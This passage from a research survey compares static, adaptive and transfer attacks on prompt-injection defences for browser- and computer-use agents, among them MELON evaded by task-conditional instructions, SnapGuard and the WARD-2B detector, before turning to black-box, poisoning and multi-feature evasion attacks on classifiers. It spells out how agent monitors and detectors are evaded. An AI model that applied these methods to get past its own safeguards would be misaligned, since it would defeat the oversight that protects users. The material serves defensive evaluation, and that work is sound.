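| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense (shows the agent examples of caution) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
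| WARD-2B (detector trained on attacks) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| LLaVA prompt (asks a vision model whether the page is an attack) | 89.3% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average compromise rate of about 92% for adaptive attacks on both browser-use and computer-use agents, but the static pages already averaged about 81% on browser-use agents and 78% on computer-use agents. Most of the defences had failed against the static pages. Static testing was enough to show that these defences were weak, and the adaptive attack raised their compromise rates by only a few points.

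SnapGuard is the clearest case of a static test misleading a defender. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and the static pages happened to have large uniform areas that triggered it. The adaptive attacker could choose a busier background for some pages and received SnapGuard's measured values after each attempt. A defence that seems to detect attacks may be responding to an incidental feature of the test data, like the MNIST detector that relied on blank borders.

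DeAction held up better on browser-use agents, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

The choice of fixed test can matter more than whether the attacker adapts. On an older set of pop-ups that openly state the malicious instruction, WARD-2B reduced the compromise rate to 0% on both types of agent. On the new static pages, it let through 87% and 91.5%. The new pages don't contain the explicit instructions that WARD-2B had learned to spot, though nobody had adapted the pages to it.

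Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The compromise rate fell to 0% for both computer-use and browser-use agents, but the false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% for both to 38.9% for computer-use agents and 76.7% for browser-use agents. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The 0% was also measured on pages like those in the training data, so it is little evidence of how the new detector would perform against an attacker who searches again with it in place.

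### A smaller gap

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller difference. They tested seven prompt-injection defences, all of which Nasr and colleagues had also attacked, on two small models. For each defence, they took the highest success rate among the static attacks and the highest among six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher than the static one.

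Even these gaps may be too large. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on all of them, so they ran on 40 that He and colleagues call a "vulnerable subset". If those cases were easier to attack, some of the increase comes from the choice of cases. But the adaptive attacks may not have been as strong as possible, and stronger ones would widen the gap.

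No single correction works for every fixed test, because the effect of switching from static to adaptive attacks varies widely. The switch added 71 points for Spotlighting on Gemini-2.5 Pro (from 28 to 99), 65 for SnapGuard on browser-use agents, about 20 for the average defence on Qwen3-4B, and 5 for WARD-2B on pages that had already evaded it.

### What causes the gap?

These comparisons mostly can't show whether defences fail because attackers know how they work, since several things change at once. In AdaptiveVPI, the adaptive attacker has a description of the defence, sees the reactions and gets ten rounds, while the static attacker has no description, sees no reactions and gets one version of the page. The paper by He and colleagues formally assumes that both attackers know the defence and that only the adaptive one can query it. But its static attacks are templates that came with AgentDojo,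 so in practice they make no use of that knowledge.

Undefended models are a useful control because they have no defence for an attacker to know about. Search still raised the attack success rate from 30% to 100% on undefended Gemini-2.5 Pro, and from 0% to 75% on undefended GPT-5 Mini. All of this increase came from using feedback and repeated tries to find better attacks on the model itself. The contest also suggests that attackers can succeed without knowing the defence, because people who didn't know what they were facing beat every defence in it.

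AdaptiveVPI does not include an adaptive attack on an undefended agent, but some of its results come close to one. The LLaVA prompt and two other detectors never raised an alarm on the static pages, so the attacker had nothing to evade. Adaptive search still raised the compromise rate on browser-use agents by 5 to 7 points, presumably by making the pop-ups more persuasive. With SnapGuard, the rate rose by 65 points, so most of that increase probably came from evading the detector. The attacker had both a description of SnapGuard and its measurements, and either alone might have been enough.

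#### Adding knowledge to the same attack

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack against one defence, MELON, both with and without knowledge of how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the retrieved text rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

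On Llama-3.3-70B, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against MELON 23% of the time. A search-based attack with no explicit knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find instructions that the agent followed only in the real run. When the attacker also had MELON's paper and implementation, it quickly learned to make the instruction conditional on the task, and success rose to 95%.

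Knowledge of the defence therefore added 19 points, raising the success rate from 76% to 95%, after feedback and effort had already added 53. An attacker who got the paper first might have gained more from it and less from the queries. These results also cover only one defence on one model, and Nasr and colleagues note that the search attack varies a lot from run to run. Knowing the defence made the attack more reliable, but the 76% reached without that knowledge was already enough to show a defender that MELON could be broken.

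#### Attackers who differ only in what they know

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, isolate the attacker's knowledge in a different way. They use records of attacks on five models, in which malicious instructions reach an agent through a skill file, a reusable set of instructions for some task. The attacks use six ready-made templates. Bhatti and Vaddina compare two attackers that choose templates using half of the recorded runs and are scored on the other half. One attacker must use the same template for every model, while the other knows which model it faces and can choose a template for each.

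The attacker who had to use one template succeeded 70.2% of the time, and the static attacker with a fixed template succeeded 70.3% of the time. The informed attacker, who knew the model, succeeded 80.6% of the time. This ten-point gap does not isolate the effect of knowledge, because the runs with different templates also differed in their set-up, including whether the agent was in a sandbox. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared the static and informed attackers on matching runs, the gap shrank to 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 8.2.

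This is weak evidence that knowledge matters little. The interval is consistent with no gain and with a gain large enough to concern a defender. The static template was already the most successful one overall, which left less room for improvement. The attackers also had to choose from a short list, so they could not have invented something like the conditional instruction that beat MELON. Finally, they knew which model they faced, but a knowledgeable attacker usually means one who knows the defence.

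The attacker's knowledge had a clearer effect on whether the agent noticed the attack. GPT-5.4 flagged the injected instructions in 22.6% of matched runs with the static template and in 3.0% when the attacker chose a template for that model. The other four models' flag rates did not change. GPT-5.4's drop could matter to a defence that relies on such warnings. Across all undefended runs, attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time when the agent flagged them and 63% of the time when it didn't.

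However, fewer warnings do not always mean more harm. Bhatti and Vaddina used the same records to simulate a system that hands a task to a backup model whenever the first model raises no flag. The informed attacker caused less harm than the static one, because one of the backup models was vulnerable only to the static template. Without that backup model, the informed attacker caused more harm.

#### Taking feedback away

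The transfer tests in AdaptiveVPI measure how often attacks succeed when the attacker has no access to the target agent. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had compromised their original agent, which ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, and tried them unchanged on agents running on two other models with the same defences. On browser-use agents, the pages compromised Gemma-4-12B 84.1% of the time and Muse-Glimmer-30B 94.7% of the time. On computer-use agents, the rates were 92.2% and 83.9% respectively.

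These rates are high partly because Zhang and colleagues kept only pages that had worked on the original agent in at least two of three runs. But the defences did little to stop the transferred pages, which compromised Gemma's browser-use agent about 85% of the time with the defences off, barely more than with them on. An attacker who can practise against the same defence on another agent may therefore not need to query the real target. The test doesn't show what an attacker could do with only a description of the defence, because this attacker still gets feedback from a copy of it.

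A description alone can also lead an attacker astray, as it did in the designers' own test of the LID detector.

#### When knowledge cannot help

He and colleagues explain why feedback is so useful against most of these defences. A typical defence computes features $\phi(o)$ of the text $o$ that the agent has retrieved, and uses them to block or accept the text. The attacker controls $o$ and needs a rewording that still carries the instruction but whose features fall outside the blocked region. Each query shows whether a rewording is blocked, so the attacker can find one that gets through without knowing $\phi$, although knowing it shortens the search.

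Some defences base their decisions on things the attacker can't rewrite. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns the user's request into rules before the agent reads any outside material. If the user asks for an email to a named colleague, the system blocks emails to anyone else. An attacker who knows the exact rule still can't override it with injected text, because the program that enforces the rule doesn't interpret that text.

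RATION's other rules are easier for a knowledgeable attacker to get around. It limits how many actions an agent takes and how much text it processes, based on past runs of similar tasks. When the agent exceeds a limit, RATION prompts it to reconsider and raises that limit by half. An attacker who knew this would aim for a short injected task that uses only permitted tools and breaks no explicit rule.

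The RATION defence kept attack success at or below 1.4% on three benchmarks. On a fourth, DTap, it reduced attack success from 38.7% to 16.5%. DTap's attacks were generated by an autonomous agent rather than from fixed templates, but the tasks and the model used were also different, so the higher rate can't be attributed to the attacks alone.

Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, which have the agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, these defences would have guaranteed that the attack failed, however many queries the attacker made. Such defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do next. Because the study left them out, the 12 defences it broke are not a random sample of the defences available.

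To measure what a defence adds, an evaluator should run the same adaptive attack, with the same number of queries, on the system with and without the defence. To test whether secrecy would help, the evaluator can repeat the attack with and without the defence's documentation, as Nasr and colleagues did for MELON. Varying the number of queries separately would show how much success depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. In Nasr and colleagues' search attacks on AgentDojo, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence, and success usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

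## How much can an attacker do with partial knowledge?

Without a model's parameters, an attacker has to estimate gradients by querying the target or take them from a surrogate.

### Querying the target

How much the attacker learns from a query depends on what the target returns. If it returns a score for every class, the attacker can measure how each input feature affects the loss $L$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

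Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is a change to feature $i$ alone. Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so one gradient takes about 300,000 queries, and the attack needs many gradients.

Later methods need far fewer queries. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers. Many of the attacks that estimate gradients save queries by changing all the pixels at once in well-chosen random directions. Others search at random without estimating the gradient. The Square Attack, for example, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. An attacker who sees all the scores and will accept any wrong answer often needs fewer than 100 queries.

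If the target returns only a label, most small changes have no visible effect, because the label stays the same until the image crosses the boundary between two classes. The attacker therefore usually works backwards:

1. Start with an image that the target already puts in the wrong class, such as a photo of a cat when the original shows a dog.
2. Blend it with the original until the label is about to flip back to "dog".
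3. Query small random variations around that point. The labels show roughly which way the boundary runs.
4. Move along the boundary to a point closer to the original, and repeat.

This attacker starts with a misclassified image and uses queries to make it look more like the original, so a limit on queries mostly determines how noticeable the change is.

### Attacking a surrogate

An attacker who can't query the target, or doesn't want to attract attention by querying it, needs a surrogate model. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains a model on it, or downloads an existing model, then runs a white-box attack on that model and sends the resulting input to the target. The limited-knowledge attacker in Carlini and Wagner's detector tests worked this way.

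The main difficulty is that the attack may exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Attackers reduce this risk by fooling several surrogates at once, or by randomly shifting and resizing the image at each step so that the attack can't depend on exact pixel positions. They can also design the attack to change the features in a network's middle layers, which different networks are more likely to have in common.

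*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) compares surrogate and query attacks on data such as loan applications. A surrogate attack needs only one query to the target, which suits an attacker who wants to avoid detection. Defenders can query their own model as often as they like, so query attacks are a practical way to test it. A defender's test may therefore use a different kind of attack from the one a real attacker would choose.

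Attackers can also combine the approaches by starting a query attack from an image that already fools a surrogate, or by retraining the surrogate on the target's outputs so that it matches the target more closely.

### Comparing attackers across papers

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sorted published attacks by what the attacker knew, to try to determine how well querying and transfer can make up for not knowing the model's parameters.

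Their classification ranks two attackers only if one could work out what the other knows. For information about the defence, for instance, knowing the method and its parameters ranks above knowing only the method, which ranks above having a list of defences that the target might use. But the classification can't rank an attacker with query access and no data against one with the training data and no query access, so they can only be compared by how well their attacks work.

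Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers from 2022 onwards and narrowed them to 20. For undefended models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the main results were:

| What the attacker has | Attack | Success rate | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from queries | MASSA | 99.5% | Euclidean distance |
| Scores from queries | Pixle | 98.5% | number of pixels |
| Training data and method, no queries | BIA | 93.5% | 10/256 per pixel |
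| Training data and method, no queries | ATA | 79.7% | 1,024 pixels, by any amount |
| Training data and method, no queries | LGV | 72.4% | not stated |
| Parameters | several | 97.1% to 100% | various |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer may be easier than researchers had thought. The table shows that almost any attacker can defeat an undefended model, but it doesn't reliably show how much extra knowledge helps. The attacker who sees only labels does better than some attackers who know all the parameters, which can't be an effect of knowledge. The papers used different models and allowed different changes, and these differences are large enough to hide any benefit from knowing more.

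The attackers in the three transfer attacks have the same information, yet their success rates differ by 21 percentage points, more than the gap between the best of these attacks and the white-box attacks. Some of this difference comes from the choice of targets. LGV succeeded 90% of the time on one network and 45% on another.

Success rates also count images that the model got wrong before the attack, and undefended ImageNet models get about a quarter of images wrong. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore propose a different score, $s^2 - b^2$, where $s$ is the error rate under attack and $b$ is the error rate without one. For BIA this gives $0.935^2 - 0.251^2$, or about 0.81. The correction helps only when a paper reports $b$, and several don't.

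There is even less evidence for comparing the attacks on defended models. None of the transfer attacks on ImageNet had been tested on a defended model. On CIFAR-10, one transfer attack scored 0.167 against defended models. Two white-box attacks scored about the same, but they were tested on different models. Four of the transfer attack's five targets used an early form of adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples made for other models. The attack raised their error rates to between 41% and 52%. The fifth used standard adversarial training, and its error rate rose only from 13% to 22%.

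None of the attacks that Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered used information about a defence. Their comparison therefore covers attackers who differ in how much they know about the model, but it can't show what an attacker gains by knowing the defence.

Suya and colleagues also found that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that assume the attacker has less information. In one case, they gave the older attack the same surrogate models as the new one, and the new attack no longer outperformed it. Papers on transfer attacks also tend to give every attack the same number of steps, but an attacker cares more about time. A faster attack can take more steps in an hour and sometimes reach a much higher success rate.

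Suya and colleagues also tested whether more information leads to stronger attacks in practice. Many commercial services return scores for only the top few classes, but just one of the 164 attacks was designed for this case. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to this setting, and their version easily beat the existing one. But an older attack that used only labels did better than their new attack for most query budgets up to 100,000. As with thermometer encoding, an attacker with more information did worse, so nobody had yet found a good way to use the extra information.

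Their survey also found no attacks designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data, though this may be the most common situation outside the laboratory. Describing an attacker as having "no training data" can be misleading, because one who downloads a public model trained on similar data gets much of the benefit of having that data.

### Changing one thing at a time

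A better way to measure the value of knowledge is to keep the target and the attack fixed and take away one thing at a time. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, did this with a framework they call FAIL, which describes an attacker in four dimensions:

- **Features:** which input features the attacker knows about.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm.
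- **Instances:** which training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

Leverage belongs with the permitted changes in a threat model, not with the attacker's knowledge. Suciu and colleagues include features because security companies often hide them. A company might build a malware detector with a well-known algorithm but keep some of its inputs secret, such as a program's reputation score.

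They attacked a small network that reads MNIST digits, making 100 attempts in each setting. An attacker without full knowledge had to build a surrogate, and could see only whether the attack worked on that:

| What the attacker lacked | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| A 3-pixel border of every image | 67% | 3% |
| A 6-pixel border of every image | 86% | 7% |
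| The architecture (surrogate had one layer fewer) | 99% | 10% |
| The architecture (surrogate had narrower layers) | 82% | 20% |
| 30% of the training data | 93% | 18% |
| Control over 82% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Control over 59% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Control over 38% of the image | 80% | 80% |

The attackers with surrogates badly overestimated their chances. The one who couldn't see the 6-pixel border would have expected to succeed 86% of the time but succeeded 7% of the time. If a failed attempt sets the attacker back, as when the bank blocks a stolen card, this overconfidence may protect the defender as much as the low success rate does.

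Suciu and colleagues consider hidden features the most promising basis for a defence. The image experiment only weakly supports this, because the hidden 3-pixel frame lies in MNIST's blank border and contains very little information about the digit. The success rate of the attacker who lacked only 30% of the training data fell from 80% to 18%, so most of the loss seems to come from having to use a surrogate at all. The attack itself may also account for part of the loss. An earlier study used the same attack with surrogates and reported success rates above 80%. Suciu and colleagues attribute those higher rates to surrogates that were closer copies of the target.

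The leverage results probably understate the danger too. Suciu and colleagues discarded any changes outside the region the attacker controlled, and the attacker's expected success rate stayed at 80%. This suggests that the attacker chose changes without accounting for the restriction. An attacker who knew about it could search for changes inside the permitted region.

Their stronger evidence comes from a poisoning attack on Drebin, a malware detector that classifies Android apps using 545,333 features. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. Missing training data reduced the success rate less than missing features did. An attacker with all the features but only a tenth of the training examples still succeeded 27% of the time.

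### Black-box attacks on robust models

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, make the comparison that Fenaux and Kerschbaum couldn't. They ran 13 black-box attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Every attack could change each pixel by at most 4/255. They also report results on the adversarially trained version for AutoAttack, which uses the model's parameters.

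| Attack | What it uses | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | surrogate | 90% | 3% |
| BASES | surrogates and queries | 81% | 3% |
| TREMBA | surrogates and queries | 90% | 4% |
| SignFlip | labels | under 40% | 4% |
| Square | scores | 79% | 16% |
| AutoAttack | parameters | not reported | 44% |

Several attackers without the parameters do very well on the ordinary model. On the robust model, an attacker with the parameters succeeds almost three times as often as the best attacker without them, and more than ten times as often as one with only an ordinary surrogate. It is therefore misleading to say that transfer works nearly as well as full access, except on undefended models, where almost every attack succeeds.

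More steps or queries didn't close the gap. When Djilani and colleagues gave the transfer attacks five times as many steps, none gained much more than three points against the robust model. BASES and TREMBA still did far worse against the robust model than against the ordinary one, even with four times as many queries.

Changing the surrogate helped more. The surrogates in the table had ordinary training. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates instead, success against robust targets rose by an average of 6.4 points. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust models available, the success rate of the GHOST attack rose from 0.5% to 8%, and that of BASES from 1.3% to 12.6%. Against an undefended target, the same change lowered success by an average of 35 points. Knowing whether the target was adversarially trained therefore helps an attacker, even one with no access to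 the target's parameters.

Some of this gain comes from knowing more than that the target is adversarially trained. For BASES, the new surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller model that the target's research group had built with the same defence. An attacker who had to guess the defence might not have a model so similar to the target. GHOST used a different architecture from another group, so its smaller gain is better evidence of how much it helps to know only that the target is adversarially trained. Both attacks still did much worse than AutoAttack, which succeeded against Swin-L 26% of the time.

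These results also suggest that defenders can't always rank defences by their white-box scores. One defence, which combined a robust model with an ordinary one, came second on RobustBench, a leaderboard based on AutoAttack, but did worse against several transfer attacks than older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model made the defence vulnerable, since the attackers' surrogates resembled it.

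### What is secret training data worth?

All these results depend on which attacks researchers tried. For poisoning, mathematicians have proved results about the best possible attack, and these results seem at first to conflict.

In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Samuel Deng and colleagues study a learner that uses the Lasso to decide which features matter. Suppose that a researcher has data on thousands of genes and wants to know which ones affect a disease. The Lasso chooses weights $\theta$ that minimise

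$$\frac{1}{n}\|Y - X\theta\|_2^2 + \frac{2\lambda}{n}\|\theta\|_1,$$

where $X$ holds the gene measurements of $n$ patients and $Y$ the severity of their disease. The second term penalises large weights, so most of them end up at exactly zero, and the genes with nonzero weights are the ones that the Lasso selects. The attacker adds $k$ fake patients to change this selection. Only the data-aware attacker sees the real patients before choosing the fake ones.

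Deng and colleagues prove that the gap in success probability between oblivious and data-aware attackers can be arbitrarily close to 1. For any $k$ and any two probabilities $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$ between 0 and 1, there is a problem on which the Lasso normally selects the right features, every oblivious attacker succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon_1$, and some data-aware attacker succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon_2$. For example, $\varepsilon_1$ could be 1% and $\varepsilon_2$ could be 99%.

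The proof relies on coincidences. An irrelevant gene may happen to line up with the disease so well in a sample that $k$ fake patients are enough to get it selected. This is unlikely for any particular gene, but with enough genes it will almost certainly happen for at least one. A data-aware attacker can look for that gene. An oblivious attacker cannot tell the irrelevant genes apart and has to guess which to push, because a limit on the size of each fake entry prevents pushing all of them at once.

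Partial knowledge may not help an attacker much in finding the most vulnerable feature. On two noisy sets of gene data, an attacker who had seen half of the examples still couldn't identify it. On MNIST, which is less noisy, attackers improved faster as they saw more of the data.

Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. Take any algorithm that works on $n$ data points against an oblivious attacker, who corrupts the distribution before anyone draws the sample. Blanc and Valiant show how to make it work against an adaptive one, who sees the sample first: collect a larger sample of $m$ points, let the attacker tamper with it, pick $n$ of the points at random, and run the original algorithm on those. This is enough if

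$$m = O\left(\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right),$$

where $d$ is the largest number of values that any one data point could have after the attack, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the attacker's best chance of causing any given outcome may differ between the two settings.

An example shows why seeing the sample helps an attacker less than one might expect. Suppose that the data are tosses of a fair coin and the attacker may change half of them. An adaptive attacker can flip whichever side came up less often, so that the sample is all heads half the time and all tails the other half. No single corrupted coin behaves like this, but an oblivious attacker can get the same result by choosing at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. If that mixture achieves the attacker's goal with some probability, then one of the two coins does so at least as often,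 and the oblivious attacker can use that one. The proof shows that if the learner uses only a small random part of a large enough sample, every adaptive attack looks approximately like such a mixture, even though the attacker can still exploit a coincidence in the full sample.

The two theorems don't conflict, because the learner has different options in each. In Deng and colleagues' problem, the learner has to run the Lasso on all $n$ patients plus the fake ones. Blanc and Valiant let the learner collect more data and change the algorithm by adding the random selection step. Secrecy can matter a lot when the algorithm and the amount of data are fixed, even if a learner with much more data could do without it.

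In practice, it matters how much more data the learner needs. Deng and colleagues ran one of their experiments with 300 rows. For $n = 300$, the formula's $n^4$ factor alone is 8.1 billion, and a study of 300 patients could not be expanded to billions. The formula is only an upper bound, and a smaller sample may often be enough. However, Blanc and Valiant prove that the learner sometimes needs substantially more data. In one of their examples, the learner estimates how many different values a distribution can produce, and the attacker may delete some of the sample. If there are up to a million possible values, the learner needs on the order of a thousand samples against an oblivious attacker and a million against an adaptive one, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also cite a later result with infinitely many possible values, where a finite sample is enough against an oblivious attacker who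 adds data, but no finite sample is enough against an adaptive one.

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) found a similar gap for a standard problem, testing whether the mean of a normal distribution is zero. In some cases, the learner needs fewer samples when the attacker is oblivious. But the paper gives strong evidence that this advantage disappears if the learner must use an efficient algorithm. Keeping the sample secret would then reduce the data needed only for a learner with unrealistic amounts of computing time.

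## Does it matter whether the attacker changes one feature or several?

Suciu and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on how much of the input the attacker controls. It also depends on how many features the attacker can change at once. A detector can withstand every single-feature attack and still fail when the attacker changes two features together.

### Limits on the size of a change

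Papers usually limit a change with a norm, a formula that turns a list of changes into a single number. If the change $d$ moves feature $i$ by $d_i$, the three most common norms are

$$\|d\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } d_i \neq 0, \qquad \|d\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2}, \qquad \|d\|_\infty = \max_i |d_i|.$$

An L0 limit restricts how many features change, an L2 limit restricts how far the input moves in total, and an L∞ limit restricts how far each feature moves. Two changes can be the same size by one norm and very different by another:

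| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 features move by 0.1 each | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

An L∞ limit caps the change to each feature separately, so changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. An L2 limit caps the combined size of the changes, so a larger change to one feature reduces how much the attacker can change the rest. An L0 limit caps the number of features changed, so the attacker has to choose which features to change, but can change each of those by any amount.

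The right norm depends on the kind of change the attacker prefers. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, recommend L2 for an attacker who would rather change many features slightly, and L1, which adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, for one who would rather change a few features a lot. If each feature records whether a word appears in an email, L1 is the number of words the attacker adds or removes.

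For tabular data, Itzhakev and colleagues favour L0 because it reflects how much effort it takes in practice to alter a record. L2 and L∞ make sense only if all the features are numeric and share a scale. Without a shared scale, changing someone's income by one dollar counts the same as changing their number of loans by one. Rescaling solves this, but the choice of scale then determines which changes count as small.

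The number of features an attacker changes depends on how the data is encoded. A categorical feature, such as the purpose of a loan, usually becomes several columns, with a 1 in the column for the actual purpose and a 0 in the others. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that switching from one category to another changes two columns. So an applicant who changes one answer on the form makes a change of size 2 by L0.

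### A detector with six removable features

Suppose a detector adds up points for suspicious features and flags any item that scores 10 or more. The attacker can remove six of the features, worth 5, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points. Half of the malicious items have all six and no others, so they score 14. The other half have the same six plus one point that the attacker can't remove, so they score 15.

To get an item past the detector, the attacker has to remove at least 5 points if the item scores 14 and at least 6 if it scores 15.

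| Attack | Items scoring 14 | Items scoring 15 | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at random | 1 of 6 choices works | 0 of 6 choices work | 8.3% |
| Remove the best single feature | always works | never works | 50% |
| Remove a random pair | 9 of 15 pairs work | 6 of 15 pairs work | 50% |
| Remove the best pair | always works | always works | 100% |

The only single removal that works is the 5-point feature, and only on items that score 14. For those items, the nine successful pairs are the five that include the 5-point feature and the four that combine the 4-point feature with a lighter one. For items that score 15, the five pairs with the 5-point feature still work, but the 4-point feature now works only with the 2-point one. Averaging over the two halves gives

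$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{6}+\frac{0}{6}\right) \approx 8.3\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{9}{15}+\frac{6}{15}\right) = 50\%.$$

The 50% figure for the best single feature means that half of the items always get through and the rest never do. The 50% figure for a random pair is an average over items that each have a 60% or 40% chance of getting through, depending on their score. Trying again with a new random pair would therefore help, while removing the same best feature again would not.

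Allowing a second change raises the worst-case success rate from 50% to 100% and the average-case rate from 8.3% to 50%. Comparing only the two 50% figures would hide this effect, because the figure for the best single feature is a worst-case result and the figure for a random pair is an average-case result.

An attacker needs some knowledge of the weights to choose the best features, but being allowed to change more features can make up for not having it. In the table, an oblivious attacker who may remove two features does as well overall as a knowledgeable attacker who may remove only one. To succeed on every item, an attacker who may remove two needs to know only which feature is heaviest, because any pair that includes the 5-point feature works.

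The choice of norm matters here as well. Suppose the attacker can weaken a feature instead of removing it, and that removing it completely counts as a change of 1. For a detector that adds up weights $w_i$, the most that an attacker can take off the score with a budget of 1 is

$$\max_i w_i = 5 \;\;(\text{L0}), \qquad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 6.9 \;\;(\text{L2}), \qquad \textstyle\sum_i w_i = 14 \;\;(\text{L}\infty).$$

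The L2 attacker weakens all six features in proportion to their weights. This takes off 6.9 points, enough to get every item through, although the total distance is the same as for removing one feature completely.

A designer can make few-feature attacks harder by spreading the weight more evenly. If the six features carried 2.33 points each, removing a single feature would never work, and removing a pair would work only on items that score 14. The best pair's success rate would fall from 100% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues describe a measure called hardness of evasion, which is the average of the fewest changes each malicious item needs. Here it would rise from 1.5 to 2.5. But a test that removed random pairs would not show the improvement, because its success rate would still be 50%.

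Ordinary feature selection can make a classifier easier to evade. Zhang and colleagues explain that a spam filter with a smaller dictionary may be just as accurate on ordinary email, but a spammer may have to change fewer words to get past it.

### When no single change matters

In the six-feature detector, the effect of removing two features is the sum of their separate effects. An attacker can therefore test the features one at a time, rank them and remove the top two. This method can fail when features interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the others.

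Suppose a different detector looks for a link to a known scam site and for a known scam phone number. It adds 10 points if it finds either or both. Four other features add 2, 1, 1 and 1 points. A message with all six features scores 15, and the detector again flags anything that scores 10 or more.

Removing only the link changes nothing, because the phone number still adds 10 points, and removing only the phone number changes nothing either. If the attacker removes both, the score falls to 5 and the message gets through. Testing every single-feature attack would therefore give a success rate of 0%, even though the best pair succeeds every time. Only 1 of the 15 pairs works, so a random pair would succeed 6.7% of the time.

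A greedy attacker, who always removes whichever feature lowers the score most, does badly here. The first four removals lower the score from 15 to 13, 12, 11 and then 10, and the detector still flags the message. The attacker then has to remove the link and the phone number as well, making six changes when two would have been enough. The greedy attack therefore fails if the attacker is limited to five changes.

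Testing every pair would find the answer, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The number of ways to choose $k$ features from $n$ is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}.$$

With 42 features, there are 861 pairs, 11,480 sets of three, 850,668 sets of five and about 1.5 billion sets of ten. If each feature could take either of two new values, there would be about 1.5 trillion ways to change ten features.

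Attackers therefore need shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues use the gradient to pick the features that seem to matter most, try changing each one separately, and keep the best result. This is much faster than a full search, but it can overlook features like the link and the phone number, which have no effect on their own.

Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, found that random probing worked better than a greedy choice. They attacked random forests, collections of decision trees that vote on each item. The attacker starts with a malicious item that the forest flags, picks a feature at random, and replaces its value with the average for harmless items. The attacker repeats this with other random features until the forest no longer flags the item, then records the last feature changed. After doing this for 50 items,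 the attacker ranks the features by how often each was the last one changed, and changes them in that order in the real attack.

This can work against the detector with the link and the phone number because a message gets through only once both are gone, so the last change is always one of the two. After 50 probes, the link and the phone number would be at the top of the list, and the real attack would need only two changes. The probing still ranks individual features, but it measures each one's effect after other features have changed.

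Yang and Chen compared random probing with a greedy attack that chose the features whose removal lost the most votes. They suggest that random probing was less likely to get stuck on a choice that looked good at first. They give no figures for the greedy attack, so it is unclear how large the difference was.

They report that random probing got 64% of spam past an ordinary random forest by changing up to four of each email's 57 features. On network traffic with 14 features, changing up to three got 95% of attacks through. With no limit on the number of changes, the attacker needed an average of 4.1 per email and 2.8 per network attack. Both detectors would have looked much safer if the attacker had been limited to one change.

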